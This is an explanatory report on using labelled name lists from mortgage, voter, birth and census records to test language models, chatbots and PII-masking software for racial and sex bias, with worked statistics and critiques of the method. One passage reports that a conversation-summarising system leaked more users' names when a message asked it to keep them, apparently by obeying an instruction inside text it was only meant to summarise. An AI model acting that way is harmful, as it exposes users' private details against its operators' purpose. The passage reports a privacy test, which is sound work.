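# Labelled name lists in place of real people in fairness tests of language systems

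## How a fairness test with names works and where the name lists come from

A name-substitution test checks whether a language system treats groups of people differently. The researcher takes a text about a person, such as a job application, changes only the person's name, and compares the system's outputs. If the application scores higher on average with names common among White Americans than with names common among Black Americans, the names caused the difference, because nothing else changed. It is harder to determine why the names had that effect. The method works on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on narrower software that sorts, scores or edits text.

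The names come from a labelled name list, a set of names each assigned to a group because most of its bearers belong to that group, or because most people who judge the name place it there. Many researchers would rather have real people's names alongside each person's self-reported race, ethnicity or sex, but few have such a file, and using one raises privacy problems. They can instead get aggregate demographic information, in tables that give the number or share of each name's bearers in each group, with no record of any one person. Most of these tables, and most of the experiments that use them, come from the United States, and their group labels follow US official statistics.

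### One test, step by step

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to mark which ones sound angry or describe a competent person. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested whether 19 models label the same text differently when the person's name is changed.

The test starts with a template, a text with an empty slot for the name. Törnberg wrote 211 short biographical sketches with such a slot. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) used much shorter templates, such as "This was from" followed by a name, to test software that removes names from customer-service messages.

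Then come the lists. Törnberg picked 20 male and 20 female first names for each of five groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab). A program filled each sketch twice, once with a White-associated name and once with a minority-associated name of the same sex, and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the person. There were 39 questions, covering such things as whether the person seemed hireable or aggressive. For each model, question and minority group, the result is one number:

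gap = share of "yes" answers with minority names − share of "yes" answers with White names

On self-discipline, about six fewer sketches in every 100 received a "yes" when the name was Black-associated (an average gap of −0.060 across the 19 models).

A gap can also arise by chance, from which names and sketches happened to be paired. Törnberg therefore ran a t-test on each gap, which divides the average gap by its standard error. The standard error measures how much that average would vary if the experiment were repeated, and it shrinks as the number of pairs grows. With 19 models, 39 questions and four minority groups, there were 2,964 tests, and at the usual 5% level about 148 of them would look significant even if names made no difference. Törnberg corrected for this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. After the correction, 116 gaps were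 still significant.

The correction affects how to read the findings. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive, but the average gap was only 1.2 percentage points and was significant in just one model. The agreement in direction is still some evidence, but it is weaker than 18 separate experiments would provide, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The pairs tested on each model are not fully independent either, because there are hundreds of pairs but only 40 names per group, so the same names recur. A simple t-test can therefore make a gap look more certain than it is.

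### From job advertisements to language models

Economists and sociologists developed this design before language models existed, to study discrimination by employers. Survey data had always left room for doubt, because two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to the employer who reads their applications. One American response was the audit study, which sent matched pairs of Black and White actors to interviews. But no two actors are identical, the actors knew what the study was for, and hiring them was expensive. Researchers in Britain had been sending written applications instead of actors since at least 1970.

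Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the written version of the test in Boston and Chicago. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

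Bertrand and Mullainathan built their name list in two stages. They started with the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, who would have been in their twenties when the résumés went out, and took the first names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, to guess the race of a person with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many respondents did not identify them as African-American names.

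The résumés with White names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, with 2,435 résumés on each side. That is roughly 235 callbacks against 157. The test for a difference between two proportions uses the overall callback rate, 8.05%, to work out how far apart the two rates would usually fall by chance:

z = (0.0965 − 0.0645) / √(0.0805 × 0.9195 × (1/2,435 + 1/2,435)) ≈ 4.1

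A gap of 4.1 standard errors would occur by chance about once in 25,000 experiments. The formula assumes that callbacks are independent, which is not quite true when one employer sees four résumés and one name goes out many times. The gap stayed significant when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for correlation within employers or within first names. An applicant with a White name needed about 10 applications to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name needed about 15. A White name raised the callback rate by as much as eight additional years of work experience would have.

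The researchers acknowledged limits to their result. The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers, and some employers may not have noticed the name or inferred a race from it. Because the experiment used distinctive names, its result may not hold for the average African-American applicant, who may not have such a name.

The largest American successor is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications, in four pairs per job, for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Employers contacted 24% of applicants overall, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, a smaller effect than in 2004. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, and that the high overall contact rate also makes the gap proportionally smaller.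 They estimate that the worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost to Black applicants.

Their name list was reused by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, for a simulated hiring experiment on ten openly available language models. The list holds 500 names for each of four groups: Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and the model had to choose one candidate to call back. The researchers then rewrote one profile in eight versions, covering every combination of race, sex and age. The name signalled race and sex, and the graduation year signalled age.

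They ran each version 20 times, ten with the rewritten profile first and ten with it second, because models can favour an answer for its position in the prompt. The callback rate is the share of those 20 runs in which the model chose the rewritten profile. Across 76 occupations and ten different prompts for each, this came to 121,600 calls for every model version. In place of a simple difference in means, Bone and colleagues fitted a regression:

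callback rate = b₁ × Black + b₂ × female + b₃ × older + match with the vacancy + occupation + error

Here b₁ is the average change in the callback rate when a Black-associated name replaces a White-associated one, with sex, age and qualifications held fixed. The standard errors are calculated with the eight versions of each prompt counted as related observations, which corrects for some of the repetition that a simple t-test does not account for.

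Testing a model also allows a cleaner comparison than testing an employer. A company would notice if it received the same résumé under eight names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on chance to even out the differences. A model keeps nothing between separate calls, so every version can be word-for-word identical apart from the signals under test.

The results differ from those of the field experiments. The models that Bone and colleagues tested tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. Törnberg used a different name list and mostly commercial models, and all 19 models also judged people with Black-associated names more hireable, by 3.1 percentage points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained against this bias and overcorrected, since outsiders check for it most often. Neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

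### The tables behind the lists

A labelled name list is only as good as the table it comes from, and the tables differ in whom they count and who supplied the group. The one that Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled from US mortgage applications is the simplest to read. Two of its 4,250 rows look like this, with the column headings spelled out:

| First name | Applicants | % Hispanic | % White | % Black | % Asian or Pacific Islander | % American Indian or Alaska Native | % two or more races |
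|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKASHI | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TOMISLAV | 16 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A name-to-group association is the percentage of a name's bearers who belong to a group. For example, all 17 applicants with the first name Takashi put themselves in the Asian or Pacific Islander category, so the name's association with that group is 100%. To turn a table of these percentages into name lists, a researcher sets a threshold, say 75%, and keeps the names that pass it.

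This source exists because US law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and ethnicity. Tzioumis, then at the federal agency that supervises national banks, pooled 2.66 million first names from applications made in 2007 and 2010, which included 91,526 different names. Most were too rare to be informative, so he kept only those with at least 30 bearers, plus names with 15 to 29 bearers who all belonged to one group, such as Takashi. He included these rarer names because if 15 out of 15 bearers belong to a group, the true share is probably above 82%. But this rule also makes every name in the table with fewer than 30 bearers look exclusive to one group. According to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, the mortgage data also contain too many White and Asian people and too few Black and Hispanic people compared with the census.

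Törnberg's names came from a far larger table, which Rosenman and colleagues compiled from voter registration records in six Southern states, where voters usually state their race when they register. The table leaves out children, non-citizens and everyone who never registered, and the South has relatively few Asian and Hispanic voters. From the most frequent names in each column, Törnberg selected those that a text-embedding model placed nearest to phrases such as "Black American community". Such a model turns words into numbers so that related words lie close together. The table has no Arab column, so the model alone determined which names were labelled Arab. This procedure favours names that a language model already associates closely with a group, so the resulting gaps are probably larger than a random draw of names would give.

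New York City's birth records, published as *Popular Baby Names* (2020), give ethnicity and sex together, which the mortgage table does not. One row of *nycbabynames*, a software package that republishes the records, lists 71 girls named Chloe in the Asian and Pacific Islander group in 2021. According to the package's documentation page, *nyc_babynames_df*, the sex is the baby's but the ethnicity is the mother's. The data does not include the father's ethnicity, and the children did not report their own.

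These rows hold counts, so a researcher has to add up the groups to get each group's share of a name. The shares can be wrong because the city publishes a row only if at least ten babies of one sex and group received the name that year. If 12 Black, 9 Hispanic and 9 White mothers choose the same name for a daughter in one year, only the row with 12 is published, and the name looks 100% Black when the true figure is 40%. Bertrand and Mullainathan had the same problem with the Massachusetts records, which omitted any count below five, so many of their names showed an infinite ratio between the two groups. Names in birth records from 2011 to 2021 also belong to children, and they may look out of place on the résumé of a 45-year-old.

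The usual source for names labelled only by sex is the baby-name data of the US Social Security Administration, which cover US births since 1880. The data do not include race, and they omit immigrants. According to the Administration's *Background information for popular names*, the records are not edited, so the sex may be wrong and entries such as "Unknown" and "Baby" remain. Researchers often combine these data with a table linking names to race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) took race from three sources in turn (Tzioumis, Rosenman and colleagues, and a list by Elder and Hayes) and sex from the Social Security data. It kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and sex.

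Until recently, the census helped only with last names. In April 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau released its first data on first names since 1990, broken down by race and Hispanic origin and, in a separate table, by sex (*Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). Some names are strongly associated with one group. In 2020, 91% of people named Garcia chose Hispanic, and most first names belong to one sex at least 95% of the time, according to the Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). The new tables come closest to covering the whole population, so they are a natural check on lists drawn from mortgages or voter files. But they don't give combinations of first and last names, so anyone who wants a full name like Lakisha Washington still has to assemble it. The complete files are in the Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and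 Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

| Source | People counted | Who states the group | Size | Smallest count shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzioumis | US mortgage applicants, 2007 and 2010 | The applicant (race and ethnicity) | 4,250 first names | 30, or 15 if all are in one group |
| Rosenman and colleagues | Registered voters in six Southern states | The voter (race and ethnicity) | About 136,000 first names | 25 |
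| *Popular Baby Names* | Babies born in New York City, 2011–2021 | The mother, for her own ethnicity; the baby's sex is on the birth record | 21,612 rows | 10 per year, sex and ethnic group |
| Social Security Administration | People born in the US since 1880 who have a card | The card application (sex only) | All applications on file in March 2025 | 5 |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US residents in 2020 | The census response (race and ethnicity; sex) | 53,615 first names, 156,621 last names | 100 |

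### Testing a system and labelling a person

The same tables serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. In a name-substitution test, the researcher puts listed names into invented texts. If one of those texts is a job application from Lakisha Washington, the applicant is fictional, and nobody draws a conclusion about any real woman with that name. In name-based inference, an analyst takes real people whose race or sex is unknown and assigns it based on their names.

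Tzioumis made his table to infer people's race from their names. American lenders do not collect race for car loans or credit cards, so an examiner checking whether a lender treats Black borrowers worse has to estimate which borrowers are Black. Tzioumis considered such fair-lending reviews perhaps the best use of his data. Researchers also infer race from names in other records. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, for example, uses the Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications.

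A name table can supply good names for a test and still misclassify most of the Black people to whom an analyst applies it. A tester can pick a few dozen names that are strongly associated with one group and ignore the rest, but an analyst has to use whatever names the customers have, and for some groups those names are weak evidence of group membership. When Tzioumis tried his table on 20,000 mortgage applicants who had stated their race, most of the White applicants had first names whose bearers were more than 85% White, while most of the Black applicants had first names whose bearers were less than 20% Black.

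A badly chosen name in a fairness test blurs the contrast between two lists and usually makes a real gap look smaller, whereas a wrong guess in name-based inference assigns a false race or sex to a real person. This report is mainly about tests with invented texts. Name-based inference matters here mostly because it draws on the same data and because a test can end up labelling real people.

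## The case for using labelled name lists instead of real people's names

The first argument for aggregate tables is that real names with self-reported race are scarce and private. The privacy problem was especially serious for Mansfield and colleagues, because they were testing software that removes names from text to protect privacy. A file that links names to race is the sort of record that such software should keep from leaking.

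Aggregate tables avoid both problems, and they are also large. Tzioumis estimates that his mortgage table reflects 85.6% of names in the US population. In 2020, Mishra, He and Belli tested name recognition with 15 names for each combination of race and sex, so a single name that the software always missed would move a group's error rate by almost seven percentage points. Mansfield and colleagues could draw on more than 4,000 names.

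Anyone can download the tables, so other researchers can repeat a test or use the same names to test a new system. Researchers still use the tables. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gave language models fill-in-the-blank sentences with two names to choose from, and took its race labels from the voter table that Rosenman and colleagues compiled.

### From names to groups

Some people with Black-associated names are not Black, so a result about names is not automatically a result about people. Mansfield and colleagues argue that if most people with a certain name have identified themselves as members of one group, and the software misses that name more often than names common in another group, then members of the first group face a higher privacy risk. The researchers say that names are not a proxy for race or gender. Their argument still holds, because the software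 leaves everyone with that name exposed, whatever their race, and most of those people belong to the first group.

How much higher the group's risk is depends on how many of its members have such names. Suppose a tenth of them do, the software misses those names 50% of the time, and it misses all other names 20% of the time:

group's rate = 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%

A group with none of the hard names would have a rate of 20%, so a 30-point gap between names shrinks to a 3-point gap between groups. The argument could fail if the group's other members had unusually easy names, and testing only distinctive names cannot rule that out. This matters most for Black Americans, since most of the Black applicants in Tzioumis's check did not have distinctively Black names.

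None of this helps the people with the hard names. Their risk is the full 50%, which seems reason enough to fix the software whatever the group average is.

### Three products and 32 messages

PII masking is the automatic detection and removal of personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. When the software fails to detect a name, the name stays in the text for anyone who later obtains the file. The measure of this failure is the false negative rate:

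false negative rate = names missed ÷ names present

Mansfield and colleagues tested Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's open-source Presidio. They chose the first two for their reach, as Amazon and Google together had 43% of the cloud services market.

The researchers made the 32 templates from real customer-service conversations and also changed identifying details such as locations and reference numbers. Some templates are full sentences, such as a complaint that nobody has answered yesterday's message, and others are chat fragments, such as a booking code followed by a name. The products missed about 6% of names in the easiest template and all of them in the hardest, which therefore can't show any difference between groups.

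To build their lists from the mortgage table, the researchers kept names for which more than 75% of bearers reported the same race or ethnicity. Only 21 Black-associated names met that threshold. No names met it for American Indians or for people of two or more races, so the mortgage lists leave those groups out.

The groups' names also differ in how common they are, and a masker might simply be worse at rare names. The average White-associated name had about 41,000 bearers, the average Black-associated name about 22,000, and the average name associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people fewer than 500. The researchers therefore matched the names by frequency in two sets. They limited the first to names with between 2,000 and 150,000 bearers, which left 20 Black-associated, 172 Hispanic-associated and 1,000 White-associated names with similar frequencies. Too few Asian and Pacific Islander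 names were that common, so in the second set they compared 441 of them with 1,000 comparably rare White-associated names.

Matching names by count rules out one other explanation for a gap, provided the counts are right. Mansfield and colleagues say their counts come from the 2010 census, but the Census Bureau released no table of first names from that census, so the counts' actual source is unclear.

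A third list came from New York City's birth records for 2011 to 2018, and a fourth held the names of members of Congress. The researchers did not match either list by frequency. The table gives the share of names that each product missed.

| List | Group | Names | Google (%) | Amazon (%) | Presidio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, first set | Black | 20 | 18.1 | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| | Hispanic | 172 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 24.7 |
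| | White | 1,000 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Mortgage, second set | Asian and Pacific Islander | 441 | 51.2 | 38.2 | 29.2 |
| | White | 1,000 | 18.6 | 25.3 | 25.8 |
| New York births | Asian and Pacific Islander | 165 | 43.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| | Black | 226 | 56.3 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| | Hispanic | 389 | 34.2 | 20.1 | 21.2 |
| | White | 592 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 25.9 |
| Congress | Asian and Pacific Islander | 16 | 12.1 | 23.0 | 11.7 |
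| | Black | 56 | 9.7 | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| | Hispanic | 48 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| | White or other | 419 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 7.7 |

The widest gap is in the second mortgage set, where Google's product missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18.6% of White ones. Amazon's gap on the same names was also significant, but Presidio's was not. Short names and names that double as ordinary words account for only part of such gaps.

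The researchers could use the New York names to look at race and sex together. Names of Black girls had the highest miss rate on all three products. Google's miss rate was 62.8% for these names and 25.2% for names of White boys. The difference between Black girls' and Black boys' names was not significant. Differences by sex alone were mostly smaller than differences by race.

To compare lists with different numbers of groups, Mansfield and colleagues calculated how far each group's rate lies from the rate for the whole list, and averaged those distances. For Google on the second mortgage set, where the overall rate was 28.6%, the sum is:

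(|51.2 − 28.6| + |18.6 − 28.6|) ÷ 2 = 16.3 points

The next-largest figure for race was 8.9 points, for Google on the New York names. The largest for sex was 4.4.

For each template, the researchers averaged the miss rate over all the names in a group, then tested for differences between the groups' 32 averages. Because they ran 15 tests, they used a strict cut-off (p < 0.003). A significant result means that the gap held up across different sentences, but it does not establish that the gap would hold with other names from the same group. The first mortgage set has only 20 Black-associated names, so replacing one that a product always catches with one it always misses would raise the group's miss rate by five points. Presidio's gap of 9.5 points between Black and White names is equivalent to about two such replacements. The New York list, with 226 Black-associated names, is much better evidence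 of whether a gap would hold with other names.

### Members of Congress as a check with real people

Members of Congress are among the few people whose names and self-reported race are already public, so Mansfield and colleagues could use them without exposing anyone. They describe a set of 540 members, of whom 530 appear in the results. This time they filled the templates with full names, which are easier to recognise than first names alone, and the miss rates fell to between 7% and 13% overall.

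Asian and Pacific Islander members still had the highest rate on every product. On Amazon's, it was 23.0%, compared with 12.1% for the "White or other" category, which includes everyone who did not report belonging to another group. Google's product was also significantly worse on Black members' names than on White members' names. Presidio showed no significant differences.

The check supports the direction of the gap found with the mortgage names, but it gives little information about the size because it includes only 16 Asian and Pacific Islander members, each of whom accounts for about six percentage points of that group's rate. The list also has only three Indigenous members. This illustrates the scarcity argument that even where real names with self-reported race are freely available, there are too few to measure most groups precisely.

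### When the lists disagree

The products differ in which group's names they handle worst, and the order of the groups for a single product also changes between lists. In the first mortgage set, Amazon did worst on Hispanic names, Presidio on Black names and Google, by a very small margin, on White names. Amazon missed far more Asian and Pacific Islander names than White names in the second mortgage set, but fewer in the New York set. Google missed Black and White names at almost the same rate in the mortgage data, but missed Black names nearly twice as often as White names in the New York set.

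Mansfield and colleagues call this "not an issue, but a feature" of using several datasets. Their lists cover people of different ages and places, and they think a responsible test has to account for the variety of people who use a system. The mortgage names belong to adults, while the New York names belong to children and include Egypt, Empress and Major. A masker could plausibly do well on the adults' names and badly on the children's.

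The reply is a good reason to test on more than one list, since someone who had used only the mortgage names would have found no sign that Google's product handled Black names worse than White ones. But it also limits what the people who make it can claim. If the ranking depends this much on the list, no single number describes how a product treats a group, and a claim such as "Google's masker fails Black people" is shorthand for its results on particular names.

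The researchers also "strongly condemn" using their data to predict a person's race or gender from a name without consent. Although they support using aggregate tables, they suggest a better source for future work, a database to which people could choose to contribute their names and their own descriptions of themselves.

### Name detection since 2022

The error rates in the table describe products as they stood in 2022. Many developers have since turned to large language models to find and remove personal information. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these models and two conventional tools.

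The study sorted names by how confusable they are rather than by race. Its baseline was the 100 most popular first names for American boys and the 100 for girls over the past century. It compared these with about 12,000 real names from around the world that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name one letter away from Albania. Each name appeared in five short texts that would make sense for a person or a thing, which gave roughly 60,000 test cases.

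Eleven of the 12 models missed between 0.4% and 4% of the popular names. All 12 missed between 13% and 41% of the confusable names, which the researchers had chosen to be hard. People found them hard too: in a survey with 204 respondents, volunteers recognised about two-thirds of a selection of confusable names as human. Pham and colleagues later added two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash (Google has since released Gemini 4), which missed only 7–8% of the confusable names and almost none of the popular ones.

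These figures suggest that software now rarely misses a common American name in a short, clean sentence. They cannot be compared directly with the 2022 rates because the customer-service templates were messier. They also do not show whether the gaps between racial groups have closed, since a low average could hide more frequent misses for a group whose names are mostly uncommon.

Pham and colleagues show that a test can uncover unequal protection without racial labels. Their results identify the kind of name that causes failures, so a developer who only wanted to repair the software could work from them. But to learn whether the failures fall mainly on one community, the developer would have to connect the names to groups again, and the aggregate tables are still almost the only resource for doing that.

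### Testing a chatbot with its users' own requests

Masking software either detects a name or misses it, but a chatbot's answer to a named user seldom has one correct form, so a test needs a different measure. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI developed one for ChatGPT. They define first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier work on fairness concerned people subject to an institution's decisions, such as job applicants.

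ChatGPT often has its user's name, because people include it when they ask for help with an email, and the chatbot can retain it from earlier conversations. The team ran a name-substitution test with real ChatGPT requests as templates. They had the model answer each request again under different user names, such as a female-associated name and a male-associated one.

A labelled name list let OpenAI test the effect of a name without knowing who wrote each request. The two versions of a request differed only in the name. To compare the answers that real Black and White users received, OpenAI would have had to know each user's race and separate the effect of the name from differences in what people ask about.

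The requests were still private, and the team did not want to read them. A language model, GPT-4o, read the transcripts, compared the answers and gave the researchers only overall patterns. People could inspect chats from public collections.

This arrangement depends on the model keeping private details out of what it reports. Pham and colleagues tested a related system, Anthropic's Clio, which uses the company's Claude models to summarise user conversations without personal information. In simulated conversations, an average of 3.9% of the confusable names appeared in the summaries. The figure rose to 18.2% when the user's message included a request to keep the name as written, apparently because the model sometimes followed an instruction that it should only have summarised. Clio is a different system, and newer models would probably do better. OpenAI's main results are also numerical scores,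 which are less likely to leak private details than written summaries are.

The main score works on pairs of answers. For each pair, GPT-4o rates how far the difference between the two answers reflects a harmful stereotype about the two groups. Call this rating h. It then rates how far the same two answers would reflect a harmful stereotype if each had gone to the other group, and the second rating is subtracted from the first:

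harmful-stereotype score = average of [h(answers as given) − h(answers swapped)]

One request was for five simple "ECE" projects. A user with a female name got projects in early childhood education, and a user with a male name got projects in electrical and computer engineering. The first rating for such a pair would be high and the second low. The score is the difference between the two ratings because a chatbot can give different answers to the same request by chance. If the name had no effect, men would get the early childhood education projects as often as women, and the score over many requests would be about zero.

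The study covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, six models and 66 kinds of task. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a public summary of the work, names led to harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. Answer quality did not differ between groups. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story produced more stereotypes than most, so the average is low partly because many requests leave little room for stereotypes.

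Because of the subtraction, a model that follows a stereotype in some answers and reverses it in others can score near zero, even though the name changed both kinds of answer. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected for some biases, and this score could miss a mixture of old bias and overcorrection.

Human raters judged some of the public chats to check GPT-4o's ratings. They agreed with the model more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity, where the model also found fewer harmful stereotypes. The low scores for race are therefore weaker evidence of fair treatment than those for gender, because the model may be missing stereotypes that people would notice.

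OpenAI lists further limits. Not all users share their names, and other information in a conversation probably also affects the answers. The study dealt mainly with English, two genders and common American names, so it provides little evidence about users elsewhere.

Developers can test one model after another with the same names and requests, which is a large part of the method's appeal to them. Eloundou and colleagues used it to compare models before and after the later stages of training, and found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, considerably reduced the biases. OpenAI kept using the measure after the study, and included a first-person fairness evaluation in the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the documents that set out each model's safety tests.

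## The case against letting names stand for people's identities

Mansfield and colleagues said names are not a proxy for race or gender, but they still sorted names by group, as nearly everyone who runs these tests does. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) object to this practice in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, written for researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text. Three of the four authors are trans, and they expect popular software for guessing gender or race to do poorly on their own names.

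Their conclusions are milder than the title suggests. They reject guessing real people's identities from names, but they accept, with reservations, tests that use invented people.

### How names sort people, and how people resist it

A name identifies a person and also places them in categories that matter in a particular society. Labelled name lists rely on this second function, which varies a great deal by place and time. South Indian names often indicate caste. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, which regulates names closely and accommodated these two only after a court judgment. In the United States, some names have shifted from one sex to the other.

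People's own choices also make names harder to sort into groups. Immigrant parents may pick a name to assert where the family comes from or to protect the child from discrimination. Many Chinese professionals use a Western name at work. Trans adults often rename themselves, and in one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names chose a gender-neutral one. A name list would put many of these people in the wrong group or in none.

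Gautam and colleagues adopt a rule from the sociologist Sasha Weitman, who studied a century of first names in Israel's population registry. *Some Methodological Issues in Quantitative Onomastics* (Weitman, 1981) limits the conclusions researchers may draw from names to the people who chose them, excluding the people who bear them. A baby has no say in its name, so the name is evidence about whoever chose it. The conclusions must also concern groups of name-givers, such as social classes or generations, not individual parents.

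New York City's birth records suit Weitman's rule well because the ethnicity they list is the mother's. A researcher can use them to say that a name was popular with Black mothers in the city, but the rule forbids saying that a particular woman with that name is Black.

The rule fits some other tables less well. The census figure for the name Garcia, for example, is a count of the bearers' own answers, so inference enters only when someone applies the figure to a particular Garcia. The rule also doesn't account for people who choose their own names. A trans woman who renames herself is both giver and bearer of the name, and her choice may well reflect her gender.

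### Objections to the measurement

The only way to tell how often name-based guesses about identity are wrong is to ask the people concerned, and the answer holds only for people like them. The best-known check used survey responses from nearly 20,000 people who had published social science articles, mostly in the United States, and Gautam and colleagues point out that it would be of little use for a system whose users live in India. As the survey team explains in Springer Nature Communities' *What's in a Name?*, they were studying who publishes research, not testing name software, and they had to ask people directly because they wanted to know about sexuality, disability and class background.

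Ambiguous names cause a different problem. Suppose a tool estimates that 60% of people called Miaoran are women. A researcher who labels them all female mislabels 40% of them, always as women. Dropping the name instead changes who is in the sample. Gautam (2026) restates the argument in a doctoral thesis, *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, and adds that researchers who use names as examples of a group usually drop the ambiguous ones, even when most names are ambiguous.

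Dropping rare names from a list excludes many names but few people. Israel's registry held 91,774 first names with ten or fewer bearers each. These made up over 90% of all the names, but Weitman found that only 3% of the population had one. Dropping ambiguous names can exclude far more people. A list built from the US mortgage table with a 75% threshold leaves out the names that most Black Americans have.

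Gautam and colleagues also object that researchers treat several different things as one. How people identify, how they grew up, how they present themselves and how others see them can all differ, and a name may be decent evidence for one and poor evidence for another. Their example is Mohammad's 2020 analysis of computational linguistics papers, which used authors' names to study how many papers women write and how often others cite them. The first question is about who the authors are, while the second is about how other researchers see them. Someone deciding whether to cite a stranger may have only the name to go on, so the same label could be wrong for studying authorship and right for studying citation.

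### Objections on ethical grounds

Software that guesses gender from names often misgenders trans people, which Gautam and colleagues describe as harming their dignity and autonomy. It misgenders non-binary people almost every time, because it usually has no category for them. The errors therefore fall mostly on people who are already marginalised. When software guesses religion or ethnicity, even a correct guess can endanger someone from a persecuted group.

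Labels also remain in use after the study that produced them. In 2012 Vogel and Jurafsky published a list of authors in natural language processing, each marked as male or female, and other researchers have continued to use it. It misgenders some of those scientists and lists others under names they no longer use.

Names also attract stereotypes of their own. Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and software that had learned this association might serve people named Kevin worse. A developer would discover this problem through a name-substitution test, so it is a good reason to be careful with names but hardly an argument against such tests.

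The remaining objection is that researchers teach each other to take these labels for granted. Each time they treat a name as simply "female" or "Black", they reinforce the popular belief that names and identities match, and they often apply American racial categories in places where those categories mean little. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) is a recent example of how such conventions become established. In this test, language models rate the pain of patients who differ in name, with two names for each combination of race and sex. Three of the 16 names (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker and Lakisha Washington) had already appeared on Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés more than 20 years earlier. A Chinese name, Wei Zhang, and a Japanese name, Hiroshi Tanaka, together stand for Asian men.

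### What Gautam and colleagues allow

Their verdicts depend on whether a study is about names, about imaginary people or about real ones.

| What the researcher does | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Studies which concepts a model associates with a name | Madeleine and kindness | Acceptable |
| Shows that a model links a name to a pronoun or a sex, as people commonly do | Marius and "he" | Acceptable |
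| Studies which social groups chose certain names | A generation of parents | Can be acceptable |
| Studies how people perceive identity from names | The race that readers attribute to a name | Can be acceptable |
| Uses imaginary people to draw conclusions about a group | Invented people whom the researcher assumes to be exclusively female | "Marginally acceptable" |
| Presents results about real people on the strength of their names alone | Counting women among the authors of research papers | Unacceptable |

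They add that using names at all is unacceptable without close attention to where, when and among whom the names are used.

By the standards of Gautam and colleagues, the same experiment can be more or less acceptable depending on what the researcher concludes from it. In the fill-in-the-blank test in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, six models gave about 300,000 responses and favoured names that were less typically male, older, more popular and more associated with White people. Gautam and colleagues accept this kind of work when the conclusion is about names. A researcher who reads the result as bias against Black people is using the names to represent a group, which Gautam and colleagues find only marginally acceptable.

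Mansfield and colleagues' work on masking software falls between two of the verdicts. They concluded that members of some groups face a higher privacy risk, which is a claim about real people. But they based it on how people with each name had described themselves, and they did not label anyone. For members of Congress, they had each person's own description, so the objection does not apply there.

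### Which objections reach a test with invented people

The injuries to individuals do not arise when the people are invented, because a patient called Lakisha Washington who does not exist has no identity for a researcher to get wrong. Unmeasurable error is mostly not a problem either, because the tester is not guessing anyone's identity. It becomes a problem again if the tester claims to know how a system treats a whole group, since the accuracy of that claim depends on how many members of the group have names like those on the list.

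The objection about dropped names applies fully here. A gap between Lakisha and Emily shows that a system handles those names differently, but it is weak evidence of how the system would treat a Black woman called Michelle.

Testing with lists of men's and women's names also erases non-binary people, and there is some evidence of what a tester could miss. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to describe themselves as members of 15 groups, each a combination of a race or ethnicity and a gender. The self-descriptions for non-binary people were generally the least varied, and they contained the most words that distinguished them from the descriptions for men. A test that used only men's and women's names could not have found this.

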